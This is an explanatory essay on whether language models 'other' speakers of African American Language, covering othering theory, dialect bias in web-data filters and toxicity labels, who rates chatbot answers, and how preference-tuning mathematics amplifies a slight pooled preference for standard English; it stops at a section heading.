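# Othering and the default voice of language models: whose speech and identities preference training treats as normal

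## What is othering, and what would a model have to do to count as doing it?

Othering is the social process by which a group with power treats itself as the norm and defines other people by how they differ from it, usually as inferior or alien. The term comes from postcolonial theory, the study of how empires ruled and described the peoples they conquered. Sociologists, geographers and nursing scholars have since adopted it, and a similar idea now appears in research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, argue that models which mishandle the dialect reinforce old hierarchies, because they portray it as deviant, undesirable or "different from the default norm". This comes close to accusing the models of othering, and whether that accusation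 is correct depends on what counts as othering and on how developers build chatbots.

Amazon's AI shopping assistant, Rufus, answers questions about the product a customer is looking at. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested it by manually entering questions in the mobile app. Rufus got 6 of 108 questions wrong when they were phrased like "Is this jacket machine washable?", but 25 of 36 when the verb was dropped ("This jacket machine washable?"). When it got these wrong, it typically ignored the care instructions on the page and searched for other products.

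Leaving out "is" in that sentence follows a regular rule of African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in North America speak. Many authors call it African American English. Another rule of AAL is the "habitual be", as in "he be walking to school", which means that he regularly walks to school. Standard American English, the variety that American schools and offices teach and expect, has to convey this with an adverb or leave it to context. Linguists have treated AAL as a system in its own right, not as failed standard English, since William Labov's work in the early 1970s.

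Harvey and colleagues made their AAL questions with a rule-based conversion program rather than collecting them from speakers, so they say the result shows bias against a kind of text and not yet against Black customers. Singaporean English also drops the verb. The researchers think Amazon could fix much of the problem by training Rufus on sentences like these.

This could count as othering because customers who write one way get worse service than customers who write another way. But nobody at Amazon has to think less of anyone for this to happen, and a list of the wrong jackets is not an insult. Worse service alone may not be enough to count as othering, since a bad phone line also gives some customers worse service.

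### From Hegel to the Himalayas

Accounts of othering usually start with a short, famously obscure passage on master and slave in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), about one self-aware being meeting another. It sees itself in the stranger, but it also defines itself by excluding whatever it is not, including the stranger. Brons points out in *Othering, an Analysis* that most later writers kept the idea of exclusion and dropped the idea of seeing oneself in the other. They also kept the politics of Hegel's passage, which is partly about lords and serfs.

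De Beauvoir (1949) turned this into a claim about social groups in *The Second Sex*. She wrote that man "represents both the positive and the neutral", as when people say "man" to mean human beings in general, while woman is whatever departs from that. She compared this to the way the ancients defined the oblique by reference to an absolute vertical. In her example, a man can tell a woman that she thinks something because she is a woman, but she cannot usefully reply that he thinks the opposite because he is a man, since nobody regards being a man as a peculiarity.

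De Beauvoir thought that seeing others as Other was common and not in itself sinister. Three travellers who happen to share a train compartment are enough to make vaguely hostile "others" of the remaining passengers. Usually this becomes mutual, as when a villager who distrusts foreigners goes abroad and discovers that he is one. She wanted to explain why it had never become mutual between the sexes. Numbers could not be the reason, because women are not a minority. Her answer was that women lacked the concrete means to organise as a group that could reverse the definition, because they lived dispersed among men and were tied to particular men by home, money and standing. On this account, otherness lasts only when one group can define another and the second cannot effectively challenge the definition.

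Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978) made a similar argument about geography. According to Jensen's *Othering, identity formation and agency* (2011), Said described an imagined Orient that Europeans, writing for other Europeans, reduced to a few traits, held at a distance and treated as a kind of sickness.

*The Rani of Sirmur* (Spivak, 1985) made "othering" a working concept. Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak, a literary critic, was reading early nineteenth-century East India Company records on the small hill states of the lower Himalayas, and she picked out from them what she called "three random examples of othering".

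Jensen finds three kinds of othering in colonial records. The first is showing subordinates who holds power. At the end of 1815, Captain Geoffrey Birch was riding about the hills and explained in a letter that he was making the journey so that the people would know "who they are subject to". The second is portraying subordinates as morally inferior, as when a general described "these highlanders" as having the brutality of primitive times without the courage, and the depravity of modern times without the refinement. The third is reserving knowledge for the master. The East India Company's Board of Control did this when it argued in a letter that the Indian army should not have access to certain knowledge and technology.

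Spivak stresses how unimportant Birch is. Junior officers on horseback, as well as policymakers, made people see themselves as "other" in their own country, and her account holds whether or not Birch understood what he was part of.

Spivak's essay has some problems as history. Its central figure is the Rani, a queen who threatened to burn herself to death. *'The Rani of Sirmur' revisited* later drew on a close reading of the records and found "profound discrepancies" between Spivak's interpretation and the conditions of the time. This probably matters more to historians of the hill states than to people who use the concept of othering, which no longer depends on the Rani's story.

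### Definitions in current use

Jensen, a Danish sociologist, gives the definition of othering that is easiest to test against evidence. He describes it as processes in discourse by which powerful groups define subordinate groups into existence, in a way that reduces them and ascribes problematic or inferior characteristics to them. These processes also reinforce the powerful groups' sense that they are legitimate and superior, and shape the identities that subordinate groups can form. He adds that the powerful "may or may not make up a numerical majority"; the British in India, for example, were a minority. This matters for AI because the people who choose and judge training data are few compared with the people who use the product.

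Jensen built on two earlier definitions. The sociologist Michael Schwalbe described othering as a dominant group defining an inferior group into existence, and Ruth Lister described it as drawing a line between "us" and "them" that also divides the more powerful from the less powerful.

A much looser definition comes from powell and Menendian, in *Belonging without Othering*. They count any dynamics, processes or structures that deny people full and equal membership in society, or fail to accord it, on the basis of group identity, whether this happens "consciously or unconsciously". They treat othering as something that goes on, and not as an attitude that somebody holds. No group is the natural other, they say: a majority can end up in that position, so can a rich group, and members of an othered group can join in against other groups or against their own. A machine could satisfy this definition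 far more easily than Jensen's, since structures count and awareness is optional. (Whether othering can really do without an intention, or without a self that does the excluding, is a hard question of its own.)

The chapter *Othering* (2012) takes another approach, starting from the distance that people put between themselves and others. It argues that we can understand this distance only by beginning with collective identities, not separate individuals. If this is right, a model's rude answer to one user is little evidence of othering unless it is connected to how the model treats a whole group.

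Brons is interested in the reasoning. All othering, in his account, builds up the self and the other together, by finding something desirable that "we" have and "they" lack, or the reverse. In the crude kind, people simply assert the difference: the West is rational and the East is not, men are rational and women are not. The sophisticated kind arrives there by an argument with a hidden flaw. His example is a conversation with a Dutch teenager of Turkish descent, a Muslim, who was shocked to learn that Brons was an atheist and concluded that he must have no morals. The steps were roughly these:

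1. My moral beliefs are religious beliefs.
2. So moral beliefs in general are religious beliefs.
3. This man has no religious beliefs.
4. So he has no moral beliefs.

The argument goes wrong in moving from 1 to 2, where the teenager assumes that his own case is the general one. He sees himself in the stranger, which is the half of Hegel's account that other writers dropped, and here it produces the exclusion. Brons does not claim a sharp boundary between sophisticated and crude othering, since a sophisticated argument becomes crude once people remember its conclusion and forget the reasoning.

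The pattern fits dialect rather well, though Brons does not discuss it. Someone might reason that the English they learned at school is correct, so correct English is the English of their school. They then see that another person writes differently and conclude that this person cannot write correctly. Linguists use the term "standard language ideology" for the underlying belief that one variety is correct and the others are defective. Someone can hold this belief without any ill will towards people who use the other varieties.

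Brons also distinguishes cases of othering by whether they present the other as inferior, radically alien, or both. As an example of the alien kind, he cites several scholars who argued that nouns in classical Chinese or Yucatec Maya all behave like "water" or "sand" in English, and that speakers of these languages must therefore think of the world as made of stuffs and not of things. Brons sees no wish to look down on anybody here, only scholars who needed a radically different mind as evidence for a theory. Jensen, by contrast, notes that in Spivak's version the other is always inferior and never fascinating. A chatbot that answers a dialect speaker with delighted imitation slang would therefore not be othering on Spivak's version, but might be on Brons's.

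He also says that the superiority nearly always stays implicit, so searching a model's output for insults is a poor test. One has to compare how the model treats two people who differ in one respect.

### Marked and unmarked

Linguists describe the asymmetry that de Beauvoir noticed using the terms "unmarked" and "marked". An unmarked term, such as "man" or "nurse", brings to mind what people assume when nobody specifies. A marked term, such as "gay man" or "male nurse", needs an extra word because it departs from that assumption. The two depend on each other, and Jensen quotes the sociologist Bülent Diken as saying that the marked term is needed to define the unmarked one.

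Standard American English is unmarked in this sense. A course called "English" teaches it without naming the variety. It isn't the default by nature. Harvey and colleagues cite linguists who argue that it is a constructed variety.

Language models show this pattern too. In an example from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six models are given the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes" and two possible continuations, "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". Five of the six pick the second. When the opening is in standard English, all six pick the standard continuation. Across the study's larger set of tweets, all six models also leaned towards standard continuations after AAL openings. Standard English is therefore treated as the normal continuation of either variety, which gives it very nearly the position de Beauvoir called "positive and neutral".

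But markedness alone is weak evidence of othering. "Decaffeinated coffee" is a marked term, but almost nobody thinks less of the drink because of that. Any system that produces text has to use some variety of language when the user has not asked for one, so having a default does not by itself amount to othering.

### Two complaints about the concept

The anthropologist Andre Gingrich complains that the concept of othering is binary, with a self and an other but no room for people in between. His complaint has some merit for language. AAL varies by region and generation, and many speakers move between it and standard English within a day. Harvey and colleagues also got mixed results when they tested five non-standard dialects on Rufus. Wrong answers were significantly more common for AAL, Indian English and Singaporean English, but the researchers do not report the same for Appalachian or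 Chicano English.

The other criticism is that accounts of othering portray the people othered as passive. The sociologist Chetan Bhatt called postcolonial theory "a kind of heroic, narcissistic victimology" in which the subordinate are voiceless. To investigate this, Jensen spent long periods in Danish youth clubs and a social project, and interviewed 23 young men from ethnic minorities, a group that the Danish press was then regularly describing as criminal and sexually dangerous.

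Some of them used the image. One went by "Perker4Livet" online, meaning "*perker* for life", where *perker* is a slur for immigrants from the Middle East and North Africa. Others refused it. At a supermarket checkout, a group of boys loudly accused each other of shoplifting in squeaky voices. Jensen reads this as an impression of the shop assistant they expected to meet, though he admits that there is no way of knowing what the staff thought. When he asked a young man called Tahir about the division of housework in his family, Tahir replied that it was "also like that in Danish families". They all claimed to be normal without claiming to be Danish, and neither of the theory's two positions covers that.

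Jensen still uses the concept of othering. He finds that it describes the situation people are put in well but predicts their responses poorly. For AI research, this means that researchers can't determine its effects from a model's output. They have to ask members of the group, who may laugh at a chatbot that portrays them as inferior, work around it or stop using it.

### Six conditions

These authors do not agree on a single definition, but their requirements overlap enough to yield a test with six parts.

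1. A norm. Something passes for the ordinary case and goes without saying. De Beauvoir puts this at the centre, and in Spivak the norm is Europe. In a language model the candidate is its default, meaning the language, persona and assumptions that it falls back on when the prompt does not specify them.
2. A group defined by departing from the norm. Jensen and Schwalbe speak of defining a group into existence, de Beauvoir of woman as relative to man, Brons of a trait that one side has and the other lacks. The evidence to look for is a change in treatment when only the dialect or the stated identity changes.
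3. Lower value or alienness. Spivak and Schwalbe want inferiority. Jensen also accepts "problematic", and Brons accepts alienness without inferiority. powell and Menendian are broader again and include groups whom people merely pity, or respect and fear.
4. Reduction to the difference. Jensen builds this into his definition. De Beauvoir has it as well, in her remark that for man woman simply "is sex". Brons's definition does without it, as does powell and Menendian's. A model would meet it by writing gay characters who have no concerns besides being gay.
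5. A party with the power to define. Jensen, Schwalbe, Lister and Spivak all insist on it. *Othering* says only that power is "often" unequal, and Brons's teenager, a member of a minority lecturing an academic, had little of it. This is the awkward condition for AI, because the party might be the model, the company, the people who judged its answers, or the society that wrote its training text.
6. Effects on those defined. For Jensen these are effects on identity; for powell and Menendian, marginality and lasting inequality. Worse answers would count, and so would users who change how they write in order to get better ones.

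A model that met all six conditions would be othering in Jensen's strict sense. A model that met only the first would have a default, as every model does. Most of the interesting results will probably fall between the two, and how to describe them will depend on which conditions are missing. For instance, treating a group as lower in value without reduction looks like ordinary bias and can be called that.

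Rufus meets the first two criteria, since one missing verb changes the treatment, and plausibly the last, since the customer gets a worse answer. Nothing in the audit suggests that it rated the customer lower or reduced anyone to a dialect. Harvey and colleagues mention a human misreading much like the one about the jacket. Warren Demesme, a Black suspect in Louisiana, asked for a "lawyer, dawg". A 2017 opinion from the state's Supreme Court treated this as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog", and so as no valid request for a lawyer. But a court can enforce its reading, and the suspect loses a constitutional protection rather than a minute of shopping.

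### How developers make an assistant

To apply the test, we need to know where a model's habits could come from. A model is developed in several stages, and different people influence each one.

Developers first collect an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the internet, and filter out some of what they consider harmful or useless. They then train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in that text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in almost any style, but it is a poor assistant. If a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, it may continue with three more questions about carpets, because a web page might do the same. Developers usually train it next on example conversations so that it learns to reply.

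Next, the model produces two replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The rater may be a paid worker following written guidelines, or another language model, which costs less. Developers store each prompt with the winning and losing replies as preference data, usually without a reason for the choice. If the winning reply on wine stains was both more accurate and in more formal English, the stored pair does not show which difference led the rater to choose it.

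Raters are slow, so developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a score. They train it until the replies raters preferred mostly score higher than the ones they rejected. It can then score millions of replies that no rater has seen. The reward model learns which features tended to accompany the preferred replies, and these may include spelling, tone, length or dialect as well as accuracy, because it has no access to the raters' reasons.

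The last stage is preference tuning. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the stored pairs. Both approaches combine many separate choices into one adjustment, and the mathematics used to combine them affects whose choices count.

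Someone who asks the finished assistant a question never learns who rated its answers during training or what those raters liked. The assistant gives the kind of answer, in the kind of English, that the raters preferred, unless something in the prompt is strong enough to change that.

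## Whose language and whose judgments go into the training data?

Raters can only choose between answers that a model is able to write, and a model learns to write from text that developers have already filtered. A group's language or judgments can therefore be missing from the training data because its writing never reaches the model, because none of its members are raters, or because those who are raters must judge answers by someone else's standard. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. Adding AAL web pages doesn't change who the raters are, and hiring AAL speakers does little good if the instructions ask for formal English.

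*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) argues that every language model is a model of whichever variety its training text represents, even if nobody knows which variety that is. It also separates dialect, which depends on who is writing, from register, which depends on the situation. A text message and a cover letter by the same person differ in register. Dialect and register are hard to separate in nearly all the evidence on filters, because much of the AAL that reaches the web is in song lyrics and social media posts.

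Web text is unrepresentative even before anyone filters it, because an active minority of users writes most of it. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), those users come disproportionately from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations.

### Word lists and quality scores

Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google researchers built C4, a widely used dataset, from the April 2019 snapshot and dropped every page that contained a word from a blocklist. The list includes slurs as well as words like "sex" and "porn", and was originally meant to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

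In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled as AAL and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. It also removed pages that mention sexual orientation. In a sample the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

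The 42% figure may be inaccurate, because the classifier learned its dialects from tweets and census data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same classifier over C4 and had three native AAL speakers check a sample. The speakers found AAL features in 45% of the texts where the classifier was barely confident, but in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names, so some of the "AAL" that the blocklist removed was probably spam.

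AAL is scarce in C4 mainly for reasons other than the blocklist. Deas and colleagues counted about 11 AAL documents in every 10,000 without the blocklist and about 8 with it. Both figures come after other filters, including one that removed any page that language-detection software was less than 99% sure was English. But the blocklist did change which AAL survived. Leaving out "is", the construction that Rufus handled poorly, was the most common AAL feature before the blocklist was applied and far less common afterward.

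Quality filters select text that resembles chosen sources. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary Common Crawl pages from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts, then used it to pick out the web pages that most resembled those sources. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

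Each effect was modest. Doubling local home values was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in a newspaper's average score, as was adding 14 percentage points to the urban share of the population. All the factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered much more: among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. The filter gave reliable and unreliable news sources the same scores, and it scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction. So a rural student's first-person article about the school dance may score lower mostly because of its topic and register, and only slightly because of the school's location.

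This filter comes closer to othering than the blocklist does. It has a built-in norm and scores other texts by their distance from it, and developers call the most distant texts "low quality". This roughly meets the first three of the six conditions, except that the filter scores pages rather than people. Gururangan and colleagues say that the filter encodes a language ideology. That seems a fair description of the choice of reference texts, which people made and rarely explained.

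### Toxicity labels

Human judgments enter through toxicity filters long before anyone rates a chatbot's answers. Developers train these classifiers on posts that people have labelled as offensive or harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used sets of labels flagged AAL tweets as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. It also found that annotators were less likely to call an AAL tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. Presumably some annotators had been reading the tweets as rude standard English.

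Later work from the same group, which Gururangan and colleagues cite, found that scores from Perspective, a popular Google toxicity detector, matched the attitudes of white, conservative, female annotators, who tended to see AAL as more toxic. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reports that developers used Perspective while training Google's Gemini and DeepMind's Gopher. Text that such a detector filters out is missing from the training data because of who the raters were.

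### What the current datasets keep

Much of this could be out of date, because C4 is old and developers have newer filters. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a model whose whole training run is open to inspection, gets about 80% of its text from the web, through two 2024 datasets, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. Neither dataset relies on resemblance to Wikipedia the way GPT-3's filter did.

FineWeb-Edu ranks pages by educational value, and its developers used Meta's Llama 3 as the judge, according to *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026). *OPEN-1B* keeps only the pages that score at least 3, about a quarter of them. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes how DCLM-Baseline was filtered with a classifier trained on 200,000 examples of good text. Half came from a collection of instructions and replies like those used to train assistants, and the rest from top-voted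 answers on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that the words that raise a page's score most include "Why", "Answer:", "Question:" and "assistant." The text used to train the base model therefore already tends to sound like an assistant before raters see any answers.

Reddit users' votes influenced both generations of filter. GPT-3's reference pages needed at least three upvotes, and DCLM's classifier learned from the most upvoted answers. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were under 30, according to Gururangan and colleagues. Reddit's voters were rating text for free, for their own amusement, years before companies paid people to rate chatbots.

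There is very little AAL in either dataset. Deas and colleagues estimate that it makes up 0.01% of documents in DCLM-Baseline and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, or about one document in 110,000. In RedPajama-v2, which is filtered much more lightly, it makes up 0.18%. They consider AAL underrepresented in all three compared with the US population, but it is hard to say what share would be representative, since many AAL speakers write their web pages in standard English.

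Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters on equal numbers of AAL and standard English web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove the AAL. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text, which is surprising given what Gururangan and colleagues found. Most of the filters also scored transcripts of AAL conversation higher than AAL tweets and rap lyrics, which suggests that register and swearing account for part of the penalty. The higher scores don't help speakers much, because few such transcripts exist online.

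The three native speakers also looked at texts with AAL features that had survived in C4, and judged that 51% were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Some of these came from corporate accounts trying to sound young ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier labelled as AAL overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. A model that learns AAL from adverts and lyrics could end up caricaturing AAL speakers even if nobody rated their English badly.

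Some newer pipelines have dropped word lists. *CuraWeb* (2026) blocks the web addresses of spam and adult sites, and keeps pages that a classifier is more than 50% sure are English. Both choices are probably gentler on dialect than C4's were. C4's word list is still used as a benchmark, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside three other filters. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list flagged 77% of those that mention transgender people and 49% of those that mention cisgender people. For sentences that mention women and men, the figures were 61% and 47%. A separate list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

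Because of that starting point, none of these figures is a share of all web text. The C4 list's result for Central Americans also looks suspicious: it flagged 99% of mentions, while the study's two trained classifiers flagged 8% and 0.4% of the same passages. A batch of sexual web pages seems a more likely explanation than anything about Central Americans. Two linguistics students said they would keep 88.5% of what the filters flagged in a smaller sample, but the researchers had deliberately filled that sample with cases where the systems disagreed.

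Whether women or men lose more mentions also depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier tracked mentions of well-known people through seven filters and concluded that women are affected most. This holds for word lists and toxicity classifiers. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. But a quality filter based on pages popular on Reddit removed 33% of mentions of Western women and 45% of mentions of Western men, and it removed far more text overall.

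All of these figures describe open datasets. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no account of filtering for harmful content in the reports for GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 or DeepSeek-V3, so the commercial filters could be better or worse than those used on open datasets.

Developers may not need to filter so heavily. DCLM-Baseline keeps only 1 or 2% of Common Crawl, but Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that, with enough computing power, models trained on unfiltered text did better than models trained on any of five filtered versions. They worked with small samples, and estimate that for the full archive the advantage might appear at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, far more than developers now use to train a model. They also scored their models mainly on how well they predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of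 machine-written texts, so it is unclear whether the unfiltered models were better at AAL.

### Who rates the answers

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) is old, but it is one of the few detailed accounts of a large laboratory's raters. It describes about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired to work on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Among the 19 who answered a survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Almost nine in ten had a degree.

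Americans were a minority of the people whose judgments trained the first assistants, but OpenAI had chosen its contractors partly for how closely their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers. A rater in Manila who passed that test had shown they could reproduce the judgment of staff in San Francisco, so nationality is a poor guide to whose standard the data contain.

Laboratories seldom publish even this much about the raters behind their current products. Academic work is often vague too. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers on getting language models to behave in socially desirable ways and found that many leave it unclear whose idea of desirable the model should follow.

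Researchers have tried to do better with two public datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a team recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. The team steered them towards controversial and value-laden subjects, where it expected disagreement, and gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Each rating links to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it, so users can check whether, say, older people or Americans liked different answers. In the team's analysis, a model's ranking depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. PRISM still covers only people who speak English and take paid work online.

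Recruiting more kinds of people does not solve everything, because raters can only choose between the answers they are shown. If both answers are in the same formal American English, a rater who would have preferred a different kind cannot show it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found much more variety in their preferences than in the responses of 21 leading models. It also showed that the usual way of collecting preferences misses some of these differences entirely. The paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, contains nearly 200,000 comparisons between answers that were chosen to differ more from each other. In the paper's view, a model has to be able to represent people's preferences before anyone can decide which ones it should follow, and it need not follow them all.

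### When a model does the rating

Llama 3's scores for educational value are one example of a model judging in place of a human, and preference data offer others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes the general method for filtering, in which a developer defines quality in writing and has an existing model apply the definition. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes preference data that pair answers with deliberately worse ones. Nobody has to compare these answers because the developers have decided in advance which one is preferred, and that preference extends to whatever kind of English the better answer is written in.

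Model judges often work from written rules. Anthropic made this approach well known in 2022, when it had a model choose between answers using a list of principles the company calls a constitution. The 2023 version includes a principle to choose the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience. A much longer version from January 2026 includes the example of a business that has told Claude to reply only in formal English, and a user who writes in French. Claude is supposed to consider whether the business wanted English or just formality, and may answer formally in both languages. A user who writes in AAL would presumably get formal English without Claude considering what the business meant, because the instruction already seems to cover that case.

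The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, allowed the assistant to speak in a wide range of accents but not to mock or exaggerate them. Like Anthropic's older principle, this guideline protects people from insult. Neither rule specifies which variety of English a good answer should use when nobody has requested one, so a model judge will probably apply its own default.

### Raters who apply somebody else's standard

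Instructions can introduce a standard that the people following them might not have chosen. Harvey and colleagues examined a set of AAL tweets that paid crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English. The instructions described standard English as the language of formal contexts and told workers to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms, delete emoticons and leave most swear words alone. Many workers went further and removed swearing or expanded contractions. In a tweet that begins "They don't really want it with us", the worker changed "don't" to "do not", although "don't" is standard English. These workers were making test material, not rating a chatbot, but raters who are told that a good answer is "professional" could easily go beyond their instructions in the same way.

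Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) argue in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* that one variety becomes the standard in AI through decisions about whose language to collect, filter, amplify or remove. This fits the evidence well. They also argue that the results are not accidents of unbalanced data. That claim is harder to accept for something like C4's blocklist, whose users wanted to keep pornography out and most likely never thought about AAL. It is easier to accept where people kept using the list after 2021, when Dodge and colleagues had published what it removed.

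Raters' own tastes are hard to distinguish from standards they have absorbed from others. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in standard English over ones that reply in AAL. Some may have absorbed the belief that AAL is unsuitable for serious business. Others may dislike a company's software imitating them, or find the imitation bad. Their choices would all look the same in the preference data.

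One AAL speaker can't represent all the others, either. The three native speakers who worked for Deas and colleagues agreed fairly well on whether a text sounded like a native speaker's writing. They agreed only slightly on whether it would be appropriate for a model to produce the text (0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and no more than chance on whether the text reinforced stereotypes. A company that hired one of the three as its AAL rater could have ended up with quite a different standard than if it had hired another.

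## How do many people's choices become one standard of a good answer?

If a company had hired all three of the AAL speakers who disagreed with one another, it would still have had to train one assistant on their choices. Most developers combine such choices with a formula much older than language models. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

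chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. The same formula can be used to estimate the gap in rewards from raters' choices. If raters pick A 60 times in 100, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Developers train the reward model to give rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

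Preference tuning then balances two aims. The assistant should give answers with high rewards, but it should not drift too far from the model it was before tuning, because the reward model is only reliable for the kinds of answer it has seen. A number called β sets the penalty for drifting. The best possible balance has an exact form:

tuned probability = original probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty, so rewards count for more. According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which multiplies every gap in reward by 10 to 100.

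### Tuning without a reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same target. It comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who rearranged the formula for the tuned model to give the reward instead:

reward = β × ln(tuned probability ÷ original probability) + β × ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels out. The predicted choices of the raters then depend only on the assistant's probabilities before and after tuning, so developers can train the assistant directly on the stored pairs. Each training step makes the winning answer more likely and the losing answer less likely, and the step is larger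 when the assistant ranks the pair in the wrong order.

### A worked example

Suppose that someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the model writes two replies with the same correct advice, one in standard English and one in a dialect. Of the raters, 80% pick the standard reply 70% of the time. The other 20% speak the dialect, and pick the dialect reply 80% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

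The stored data don't show which rater made which choice, so the two groups' choices are pooled. Raters choose the standard reply in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 of the comparisons, so its reward is ln 1.5 higher than the other reply's. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the standard reply by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the original model was equally likely to write either reply, the tuned model writes the standard one about 98 times in 100.

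No group of raters had a preference that strong. Even those who leaned towards standard English picked the dialect reply in three comparisons out of ten. A much weaker lean has a large effect too:

| Raters' pooled choices | Tuned model, β = 0.1 | Tuned model, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 60 to 40 | 98 to 2 |
| 55 to 45 | 88 to 12 | over 99.99% |
| 60 to 40 | 98 to 2 | over 99.99% |
| 80 to 20 | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

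An even start also overstates how often the original model would use the dialect, since filtered web text contains so little of it. If that model wrote 99 standard replies for every dialect one, the same tuning would raise the ratio to about 5,700 to one.

Now suppose the prompts are in the dialect, only its speakers rate the replies, and they pick the dialect reply 80% of the time. With the same formula and β as before, tuning multiplies the odds in favour of that reply by 4 to the tenth power, about a million. Even from starting odds of 99 to 1 against the dialect reply, the tuned model answers these prompts in dialect almost every time.

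Whether standard English becomes the default depends on whose choices the developer pools and which prompts the data cover, because the mathematics itself does not favour it. With the original prompt, dialect speakers would have to make up 40% of the raters to produce a tie. For prompts written in dialect, a developer could use only their choices, and the assistant could learn to answer each user in the variety they used. But dialect speakers might not choose dialect replies, since African American users in one study preferred chatbots that used standard English.

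The range of rated prompts matters because a reward model must also score answers to prompts that no rater has seen. If nearly all the rated prompts are in standard English, the model has to extrapolate from them to prompts in dialect, and a preference for standard English is an easy pattern to extend. A few dialect prompts may not be enough to correct this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a simple reward model can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every rater agrees about them. This can happen because one set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons at once, and the more common kinds of comparison can outweigh the rest. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

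The example also shows that "rejected" in preference data means only less preferred than the one alternative on offer. The dialect reply is rejected in 60% of the stored pairs, even though its advice is correct and many raters liked it. Rewards are relative too. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the tuned model, so no particular score means "bad". This matters for the third of the six conditions, lower value or alienness, because ranking one reply below another does not by itself show that anyone found the dialect defective.

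### Do real models go this far?

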